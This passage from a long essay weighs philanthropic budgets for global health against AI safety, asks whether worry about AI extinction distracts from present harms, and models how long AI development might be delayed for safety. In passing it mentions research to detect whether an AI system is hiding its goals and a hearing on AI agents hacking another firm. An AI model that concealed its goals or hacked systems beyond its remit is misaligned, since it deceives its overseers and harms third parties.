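If a foundation weighs moral views on a single scale, it should give everything to research even if it is 99.9% sure that only present people matter, so all its giving would depend on a view it thinks is almost certainly false. With 10²⁴ future people, even one chance in 10 trillion that they count would be enough. The ranking is just as sensitive to the guess about what research achieves. On the most hopeful guess used earlier, $125 for each present life saved, research beats bed nets even if future people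 don't count.

Coefficient Giving says the numbers in the second column are meaningless. Adding them up assumes that a life has the same value on both moral views, so that their conclusions can be weighed against each other. Coefficient Giving argues that there may be no neutral scale for this, because the views differ about what kind of thing matters as well as how much. It therefore accepts that it won't do the most good by any single standard, and acknowledges that many philosophers would dispute its argument.

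Good Ventures also argues from fairness. Friends who buy lottery tickets might agree in advance to share any winnings. Likewise, people with different values might have agreed to share a fortune before they knew which of them would become rich, so whoever did become rich should spend some of it on the others' causes. This supports giving to more than one cause, but it seems to support far too many, because the many people who care most about opera or their local church would have wanted a share too.

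The practical reasons for diversifying are easier to accept. Each worldview has a limited number of excellent opportunities, so a foundation that put everything into one would eventually fund weak projects there and miss strong ones elsewhere. Working in several fields also makes it easier to change direction when the evidence changes, and lets staff apply what they learn in one field to another. Coefficient Giving concedes that these reasons would matter less if one worldview were clearly far better than the rest. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but that reason is weaker for a charity, which can't go bankrupt in the same way and can take larger risks.

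The division between health and AI also depends on views about evidence, not only on values. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and who believes the hopeful guesses about how much risk each dollar of AI research removes, should spend the health money on AI research. The health money goes to nets because funders acting on the health worldview also want evidence and measurable results. That demand is reasonable if one distrusts the guesses, but two people with identical values could disagree about it.

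Coefficient Giving recommends its method only for large sums. It thinks smaller donors, or donors with firmer convictions, can reasonably concentrate on one area. A donor with $5,000 will not run out of good opportunities in either field. But if there is no neutral way to compare the two causes, the philosophical argument for dividing the money should apply to $5,000 as much as to $1 billion.

### Did money move from one cause to the other?

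Coefficient Giving's spending on AI grew rapidly in the same year that its allocation for GiveWell's recommendations rose from $175 million to $1 billion, and there is no sign that it cut one to pay for the other. It may still have traded one off against the other, since the extra $825 million for health could have gone to AI. Berger acknowledges in his letter that Coefficient Giving still has to make some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", but he doesn't say which ones.

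Dalva, a commenter on an effective altruism forum, called the $1 billion a bad decision under a wide range of beliefs about AI and biosecurity. Dalva later added that the increase would be much less objectionable if it did not come at the expense of other causes. Dalva's disagreement with Coefficient Giving is therefore partly about what would otherwise have happened to the money.

Coefficient Giving's explanation suggests that much of the money would have gone to health anyway, but later. It expects Good Ventures and other donors to have far more money for health in the coming years. A dollar will do less good then than it does now, because the cheapest ways to save lives will already have funding. Health organisations also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use much larger sums well. Coefficient Giving adds that safe and powerful AI might make the world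 so much richer that poor countries need less help, which is another reason to spend "a fixed pot" of health money sooner.

If the pot is fixed, the extra nets in 2026 mean fewer nets in 2030, not less AI research. But the increase also reflects Good Ventures' growing wealth, and the announcement doesn't explain how Good Ventures divided that new wealth between the two causes. In an earlier post about the original $175 million, Coefficient Giving reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. A foundation can use gains of that size to increase funding for both causes, although each new dollar still goes to only one of them.

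Cuts to foreign aid in 2025 gave donors another reason to move money towards health. When Coefficient Giving committed the $175 million in December 2025, GiveWell said the cuts had made needs greater than a year before, and it expected those needs to keep growing. Berger's letter lists the reduction in government aid as one reason Coefficient Giving was finding more good uses for its money. But the July announcement attributes the faster spending to the expected arrival of new donors, progress in AI and Good Ventures' wish to give money away sooner, and does not mention the aid cuts as a reason.

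GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and more than $400 million in the first half of 2026. These totals show that health giving through GiveWell grew after the aid cuts, but not whether anyone took money from AI to replace lost aid, or how much of that aid private donors replaced.

Government cuts raise the value of the next dollar because they leave excellent programmes that a donor can rescue. When donors add hundreds of millions, those programmes get funded and the value of the next dollar falls. GiveWell lowered its minimum standard from 8 to 6 in 2026 even though it thought needs were growing, so by its own reckoning the new money had the larger effect.

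### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of the AI company OpenAI, also has one budget for health and AI risk. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation would spend at least $1 billion over the following year on medical research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the dangers of AI. A longer-term commitment of $25 billion covers curing diseases and AI resilience, but Taylor doesn't say how the money will be split between them.

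The announced grants give a rough idea of how the foundation divides its money between health and AI resilience. It committed $100 million to medical research in April 2026. Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales* reports a $100 million grant in August to improve access to hepatitis C treatment, the foundation's largest at that point. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced at least another $125 million for scientific datasets, bringing the health total to at least $325 million. For AI resilience, Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* says the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. That figure is older than the latest health grants, so the gap may have narrowed.

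The foundation only began making grants in 2026, so none of this shows money moving between causes. The two programmes also don't closely resemble the options in the thought experiment. Research on Alzheimer's disease may fail, just like research on AI safety, and there is no reliable estimate of its cost per life saved. Only the hepatitis C grant resembles the malaria charity, because the treatment already exists.

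AI resilience is also much broader than preventing extinction. Zaremba lists four areas: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. He says OpenAI's early staff thought benefiting society depended mainly on making AI systems do what people intend, and that the foundation now sees this as only part of the problem. Money for AI resilience may therefore fund a study of children and chatbots, which longtermists would not usually put ahead of bed nets.

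### New wealth from AI companies

The largest new sums may come from people who work at Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at its first-day valuation of $1.5 trillion, into a public benefit fund.

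Nobody can spend that money yet, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. In January, when Fortune (2026) put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, the founders' promise would have been worth about $21 billion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated it at $38 billion by March. The share price could fall just as quickly. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the shares dropped below the offer price within a week, and that the founders could legally break their promises.

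It is too early to know which causes Anthropic's staff will fund. When Open Philanthropy began advising other wealthy donors, those donors gave more than $300 million, mostly to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Anthropic's staff may choose differently because many know people who work on AI safety and the company takes the danger seriously. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects them to support AI safety groups and political campaigns, and to support GiveWell's charities when they let advisers choose.

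Unlike the donor in the thought experiment, these donors have wealth that depends on an AI company, and some of the groups they might fund exist to scrutinise or stop that company. Transformer considers it reasonable to suspect that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, will get little of the money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, accepts no donations from AI companies or their executives, so a founder who wanted to support its work might be unable to.

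### Budgets that can't cross over

Most institutions with money for health or AI never choose between bed nets and AI research. The British government is putting £100 million into a laboratory that will study how AI affects biological risks. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, but no cash. The officials who run the laboratory can't spend its budget or the credits on bed nets.

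The same is true of many joint projects. The US Department of Energy will spend more than $500 million over five years on biological measurement and computing, as part of a project described in CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have promised $200 million over four years for health, education and economic opportunity, but that total also includes credits and technical help. Dividing such sums by $5,000 would not show how many lives the funders had given up.

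A department has a fixed purpose because a legislature gave it one. Parliament could take £100 million from biosecurity and spend it on foreign aid, so the choice exists for legislators. But they would also consider roads, pensions and tax cuts, and money withdrawn from AI might not reach children with malaria.

Private donors can similarly restrict their money to one cause. Someone who gives to one of GiveWell's funds has already chosen health, and GiveWell's staff then compare health programmes. Coefficient Giving also runs separate funds for health, AI and other causes, and outside donors can choose which to join. Its staff can't spend a health fund's money on AI research, so the fund's donors make the choice between those causes.

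A few programs try to serve both causes at once. Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10 million to $30 million on research and policy that would help people in poorer countries benefit from advanced AI and avoid its risks, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is at most 3% of what it has allocated to GiveWell's recommendations for the year.

### Money or people?

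An extra dollar for AI safety achieves little if nobody is available to do the work. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving concluded that the main obstacles for its technical AI safety team were money and skilled people, and no longer a lack of promising research. The team raised its grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 projects.

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about as much as in the whole of 2025. Berger had warned in March that total AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff who develop new organisations have less time to assess grants and a new organisation can need years before it can use a large sum. He was too cautious, and the shortage of people did not stop the field from accepting more money.

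There is still a shortage of staff. Coefficient Giving says that the main limit on its impact is staff time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. The OpenAI Foundation describes its team as still small and says it is hiring for more than 20 positions. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, reports accepting only 4% to 7% of applicants, so plenty of people want to enter the field. The shortage seems to be of experienced people, particularly those who could lead a new organisation or decide which projects to fund.

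Money can partly relieve that shortage. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay more, because AI companies offer some of the same people millions of dollars a year. But if a higher salary draws a researcher away from safety work at a company, the world gains only the difference in how much good the two jobs do. Berger says some of the people he tries to hire think the company job would do about as much good.

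The effect of the donor's $5,000 depends on which project receives it. If Coefficient Giving would have funded the project anyway, the gift frees $5,000 of its budget and in effect pays for whatever it funds next. A project that Coefficient Giving rejected, or has no time to assess, may need the money more. Coefficient Giving says it turns down many proposals, including good ones, but someone outside the field will find it hard to tell a good rejected proposal from a bad one.

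Donors also have to decide when to give. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, argued in December 2025 that if Anthropic's staff were about to give large sums to the charities he cared about, his own donations would achieve more before that money arrived. Coefficient Giving uses similar reasoning for both health and AI. The argument fails if the expected money never comes, because the need would then be just as great later.

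We know roughly how far returns have fallen in health. GiveWell's minimum dropped from 8 to 6, so the least effective programme it will fund now does a quarter less good per dollar. Returns in AI safety might have fallen much more. Coefficient Giving's annual spending on it has grown about sixfold since 2024. If each doubling of spending halves the value of an extra dollar, as in the logarithmic model discussed earlier, an extra dollar would now do about a sixth as much good as it did then. But this assumes that the whole field grew as quickly and that the number of good projects stayed the same, and Coefficient Giving believes it is finding many more good projects. It refers to a minimum standard for AI grants but gives no figure comparable to $100 for a year of healthy life.

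Health work may also run short of people. If billions of new dollars arrive, Coefficient Giving expects a big question to be whether there are enough workable plans and leaders to carry them out. GiveWell's programmes are among the easiest to expand, because distributing more nets or vaccines mostly repeats what already works.

### What a grant displaces

The opportunity cost of a grant is the value of the best alternative use of the money. The thought experiment allows only two options, so the opportunity cost of funding AI research is a child's life. A real foundation has more options. If Coefficient Giving had not spent $160 million on Resolution, it might have funded another AI project, helped farm animals or saved the money. The 32,000 lives it could have saved with nets are the opportunity cost only if nets were the best alternative.

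Whether someone faces the choice also depends on their role. Staff who assess AI grants compare each proposal with other AI proposals, because the money is already in the AI budget. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures choose between AI and health earlier, when they decide how large each budget should be.

Even then, the two causes don't compete for all the same resources. Coefficient Giving can send $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations with very little work, because GiveWell finds and checks the programmes. AI grants take much more of its own staff's time. A foundation with $2 billion whose staff can assess only $1 billion of AI grants this year could spend the other $1 billion on nets without making fewer AI grants this year. It would give up the chance to save that money for later AI grants or use some of it to hire more staff. Buying the nets could therefore still mean less AI research,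 but the loss is smaller and less certain than the thought experiment suggests.

People who give away a few million dollars may come closer to facing the thought experiment's choice than the foundations do. Suppose an Anthropic employee decides to donate $5 million. The money could buy enough malaria nets to save about 1,000 lives, or pay the researchers at a small AI safety group for several years. The gift is too small to fund every good opportunity in either field, so the main reason to split it would be doubt about which cause matters more.

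## Does worry about AI catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

Causes compete for attention as well as money. A legislature has only so many days for debate, and a newspaper can put only a few stories on its front page. Some critics make the distraction argument, which is that time spent on the possibility of AI killing everyone is taken from people AI is harming now.

Here the present good is usually protection from AI systems already in use, rather than a child saved from malaria. These systems can discriminate against people, invade their privacy, spread false information or put them out of work. Preventing such harms has no agreed price, so we can't calculate a break-even reduction as we can with nets. Present harms and AI catastrophe are also more closely related concerns than nets and AI research. People with either concern make demands of the same companies and regulators,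 and a law requiring companies to test their systems might help with both.

### What the critics fear

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes their conclusion: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." They wanted serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. They also compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand, and thought it helped technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

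In an essay for the magazine Noema that year, Blake Richards and colleagues argued that present harms might lose attention because people and institutions have a finite amount of it, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. They allowed that talk of a rogue superintelligence might at least interest politicians and the public in AI safety, but worried that using such an emotive issue could backfire.

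AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people, makes a different complaint. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), says that it takes long-term risks seriously and that work on near and distant dangers could in theory inform each other. It argues that this stops being possible once longtermists calculate expected value. One framework then, it says, "is designed to override the other", because the number of future people outweighs any harm that affects only the present, including violations of human rights.

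That is a fair criticism of strong longtermism. It has less force against people who fear that AI will kill them and their families, as Alexander thinks most people should, because their calculations can favor either reducing AI risk or addressing present harms.

Loi and colleagues also suggest that longtermists may underrate the danger that human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. If this danger is real, attention to present harms would also protect the future. They accept that showing how common this neglect is would take empirical research.

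The philosopher Price replies to the *Nature* editors with a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. Many leading AI scientists are now warning of a far greater loss, so Price thinks anyone who dismisses them needs very strong evidence. He grants that time and money are limited, but asks why we shouldn't care about both present harms and a possible catastrophe.

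His rule is a good answer to the demand that people stop talking about extinction. But we can use it only to decide when to take a danger seriously, not how much time to give it. A regulator that accepts the rule still has to decide what its 50 staff should work on.

### Do worries compete?

A 2021 exchange shows how hard it is to tell when one worry displaces another. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in the Washington Post that we should fear AI's present effects on jobs and its use in surveillance, and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander replied that harm today is no evidence against greater harm later, and that some research helps with both. Methods for learning how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might also reveal whether a more powerful system is hiding its goals.

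Some of Alexander's readers defended Acemoglu by saying that the public has a limited amount of interest in AI. Alexander responded the next day with *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*. He wrote that nobody says we should worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality, or about the war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war. Concern about one kind of police abuse probably increases concern about the other, so in economic terms the two worries are complements. Worries are substitutes if more of one means less of the other. Alexander found it odd that near-term and long-term AI risk would be almost the only substitutes anyone could name.

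Alexander's readers could name other examples. One remembered articles from early 2020 telling people to worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus. That is a real case of the argument Alexander thought nobody made, though the coronavirus turned out to be the greater threat. The best reply was that whether one concern displaces another depends on the forum. Philosophy students talking late at night can worry about everything, but the US Senate has limited time for debate, so spending more of it on one bill leaves less for others.

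Even if total attention is fixed, extra attention to AI catastrophe may not come from present harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that more attention to one field can make people care more about a wider subject, and that a neighbouring field may then gain too. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds 20 days of hearings on AI each year, 16 of them on present harms, and interest in extinction then rises sharply. If the committee keeps to 20 days and gives extinction 10 of them, present harms lose 6 days. If it holds 40 days of hearings on AI and divides them equally, present harms gain 4 days, even though their share falls from 80% to 50%. The extra 20 days would have to come from other subjects, perhaps farming or rail travel.

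### What people say after reading the headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

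In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

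Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this "capability" question mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

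The headlines about extinction raised concern about it. They increased the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If the distraction argument were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

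| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

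A low p-value means that a change this large would be unusual if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and only the increase in the top row meets that threshold. The one fall in the table is also the largest change, and it narrowly misses the threshold. It came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as a critic would expect.

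The third experiment did not reproduce that fall. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a true fall of 0.42 would be surprising. But it had no British participants and asked everyone to rate all the statements instead of one of each kind, so it was not an exact repeat. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which fairly describes the table.

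In the third experiment, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Yet they rated the impact of both about equally. Someone who had thought hard about extinction would probably not give it the same impact score as misinformation, so these ratings are a poor guide to what people would give up to prevent either.

The larger problem is that participants could rate every danger ten out of ten, whereas a legislator who adds a day of hearings on one subject may have to cancel a day on another. The experiments also measured what people said soon after reading five headlines, not what they cared about after a year of news coverage. They did not measure legislative time, research funding or newspaper space, which critics most fear losing.

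An earlier experiment by Friedrich, which Häggström describes, found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed greater support for dealing with present problems. This also counts against distraction, but has the same limits. On longer-term effects, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for advocacy and communications groups, argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people are reluctant to think about death. If this is right, such campaigns may not hold the public's attention long enough to displace much else, though they could still waste a chance to win support for regulation.

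### The argument in premises

Most versions of the distraction argument appear in opinion articles, which rarely spell out the steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies keep discussion on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from real harms today. They ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

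Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they are prominent in many industries. Tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play down the dangers of their products. A company that exaggerated the danger would risk more regulation.

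That last point is less reassuring than it sounds. As Loi and colleagues argue, a company can warn about superintelligence without threatening its current business, whereas admitting that its product discriminates against customers could immediately cost it money. A warning about the future might therefore be good publicity even if it brings some regulation later.

On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples show that politicians did not forget about present harms, but they can't show how many more bills California would have passed if nobody had spent time on the one Newsom vetoed.

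Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They concede that some trade-offs may be real. For instance, a developer worried about bias might work on cleaning the training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. Their analysis is a good reason not to assert that distraction is happening, but they use too few examples to rule it out.

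### Evidence from institutions

Publicity about extinction from AI surged in the spring of 2023. Häggström reports that Grunewald looked beyond surveys that year and examined several measures of attention to AI ethics, the field that studies present harms. The field's attention and resources grew substantially over the rest of the year. But ChatGPT was also making people more interested in AI in general, so the field might have grown even faster without the publicity about extinction.

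The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is better evidence for the critics, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues consider this natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits focus on global warming rather than the loss of local habitats. Without the fear of catastrophe, there might have been no summit, and so no roundtable on present harms.

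A better test would compare similar institutions that differed in how much they discussed extinction. Researchers could count legislative hearings and debates on each kind of harm before and after spring 2023, and ask staff which bills they dropped for lack of time. They would need the number of days spent on each kind of harm as well as its share of the total. They would also have to decide how to classify a hearing on OpenAI's agents hacking another firm, which was both a present harm and a possible sign of worse to come. They could count newspaper articles in the same way. Research funding would be informative only where one funder pays for both kinds of work from a single budget.

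Worry about AI catastrophe may be most likely to displace work on present harms at regulatory agencies, because AI experts are scarce and take years to train. If an agency moved ten investigators from discrimination cases to testing advanced models and then completed fewer of those cases, that would be much stronger evidence of distraction than a change in survey answers. It still wouldn't show that the agency had made a mistake. Häggström thinks that whether the existential risk is real may matter even more than whether one field crowds out the other. The ten investigators would be wasting their time if the danger is imaginary, but there may be too few of them if it is as large as many AI researchers believe.

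## Would slowing AI cost lives today?

A regulator that takes the danger from AI seriously might make developers wait until their systems are safer. If those systems would have sped up medical research, some people who could have lived will die during the wait. A donor who funds AI safety instead of bed nets withholds only money, which another donor could replace, but a delay meant to protect people from extinction may itself cause deaths.

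The debate is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating what humanity loses by developing slowly. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each one, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the supercluster.

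Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who counts all future lives should almost always choose safety over speed, even though this argument seems to strongly favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices might bring settlement forward by years or decades. If the future would last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses a hundred-millionth of it, while extinction loses nearly all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least that long.

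This makes waiting look nearly harmless, but only if nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. A pandemic or nuclear war that a safe superintelligence might have prevented could destroy civilisation first. Suppose such dangers carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, and superintelligence would remove them. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least roughly 0.1 percentage points, however many future people there are. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the two kinds of risk and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though he calls any such estimate very speculative.

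Bostrom's 2003 paper also considers someone who cares only about people alive now. For that person, extinction would be bad mainly because everyone alive would lose about 40 years of life, which makes it comparable to poverty and disease. But some of these people might live enormously long and good lives if the technology came soon enough. Anyone who gives this even a 1% chance has a reason to speed up the technology, and has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

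### The price of one year

A simple model shows how the balance works for people alive today. Delaying AI by a year pushes back every medical advance it would bring by a year, so the cost is one year's worth of the deaths it would eventually prevent. The gain is the fall in the probability of extinction multiplied by 8 billion. The delay breaks even when

fall in extinction probability = deaths AI would prevent in a year ÷ 8 billion.

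About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which comes to 62 million a year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, the break-even reduction is

6.2 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00078,

or about 0.08 percentage points. If AI would prevent all of them, it is 0.78 percentage points. Whether a year of safety work can achieve that depends partly on how much risk there is to remove.

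| Chance of extinction from AI without a delay | Share of it a year must remove if AI prevents a tenth of deaths | Share if AI prevents all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 78% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 4% |

Someone who expects AI to end disease and ageing, and puts the risk from AI at 0.5%, should oppose any delay, because more people would die during the delay than would be saved even by removing the whole risk. At 10%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes a twelfth of the risk. For someone who counts 10¹⁴ future people, a reduction in risk of less than 1 in a million is enough to justify a year's delay, even if AI would prevent every death.

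The model counts all deaths equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured their illnesses without slowing ageing, they might live another ten years, while an average victim of extinction would lose 40 years. The break-even reduction would then be about a quarter as large. If AI stopped ageing, both groups would lose the same long future, and counting their deaths equally would be fair. The model also assumes that AI goes well when it arrives. The more dangerous AI is, the fewer people an early launch saves on average.

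### Russian roulette or surgery

Opponents of building superintelligence sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery. The patient could die during the operation, but has only months to live without it.

His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching increases life expectancy if

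(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The 1,400 years do most of the work here. If AI would add only 20 years to the average life, the highest risk worth taking is one in three.

Few supporters of a delay want it to last for ever, so Bostrom then asks how long it should be. He assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a constant proportion each year. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the delay that maximises the life expectancy of people alive now.

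| Fall in the risk each year | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If it is very slow, launching at once is usually better because waiting achieves so little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

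If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by about two percentage points. But in the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch and had a long life, so about 2% of people lose a long life because of the wait. This loss nearly cancels the gain in safety, which is why the best delay is only eight months.

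The 2.5% annual chance of death is too high for the next few years. Bostrom gets it by turning an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant chance of death each year. At that rate, 200 million people would die each year worldwide, but the actual figure is 62 million, or about 0.8% of the population. Using 0.8% in his formula lengthens the best delay in this example from eight months to 11 years. That is too long, because today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages. But 0.8% is the right rate for a delay of a year or two, and it makes a short wait much more attractive than it appears in the table.

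The best delay also depends on other assumptions. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the year before, the best delay in the same example becomes 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should launch immediately. If, in addition, they have a typical reluctance to gamble with their lives, the best delay is 1.1 years.

Online readers of the paper objected more to its moral premise than to its numbers. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Another said people alive now also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, whereas the main models count only years and quality of life. Bostrom replied that he does not think a person-affecting view is the whole truth about ethics, but it might deserve some seats in a moral parliament. He accepted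 that concern for children favours a longer wait, but added that concern for ageing parents has the opposite effect.

### What are extra income and extra years worth?

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) examines how much extinction risk that could justify. He supposes that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

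Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. At that rate, a 1% chance of extinction each year is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% they gain from the AI, so they should use it. If the risk is 2% a year, it is as bad as losing 12%, and they should shut the AI down at once.

As people become richer, further income matters less to them and survival matters more, so at some point they should stop running the AI. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, a standard assumption, they should run it for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling, a more cautious assumption that is also common in economics, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of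 4%.

Jones's second model involves a single gamble and adds medical advances. On the cautious assumption, people should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% for 10% annual growth. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they should accept up to 29%. If nobody lived any longer, even infinite wealth would raise the limit only to 7.1%. On this assumption, the argument for hurrying therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth.

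Giving more weight to future generations can make Jones's planner more willing to gamble. In one of his examples, the same number of people are born every year, and AI doubles how long they live. The population then doubles permanently, so someone who counts every life equally would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because a society that refuses the gamble in Jones's example never gets the longer lives, while in Bostrom's paper it gets them later.

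Jones acknowledges that delaying might be better than either option if the risk can be lowered first. Houlden (2024), in "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk", extends the model to include pauses for safety work. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the pause results, and the corrected results favor a pause in some cases.

It may be possible to pay for safety research without delaying AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks what the United States should pay to make it safer. Agencies value an American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. In his central case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's national income would remove a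 quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for a decade, even if future generations are not counted.

In most of the cases Jones tries, the answer is at least 1%, or about $280 billion a year. In the exceptions, the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones chooses the figures for effectiveness himself because nobody has measured them, so his result is as open to doubt as every other estimate of risk reduction per dollar. But it suggests that a country worried about delaying medical advances should try paying for safety before slowing AI.

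### If AI replaced us

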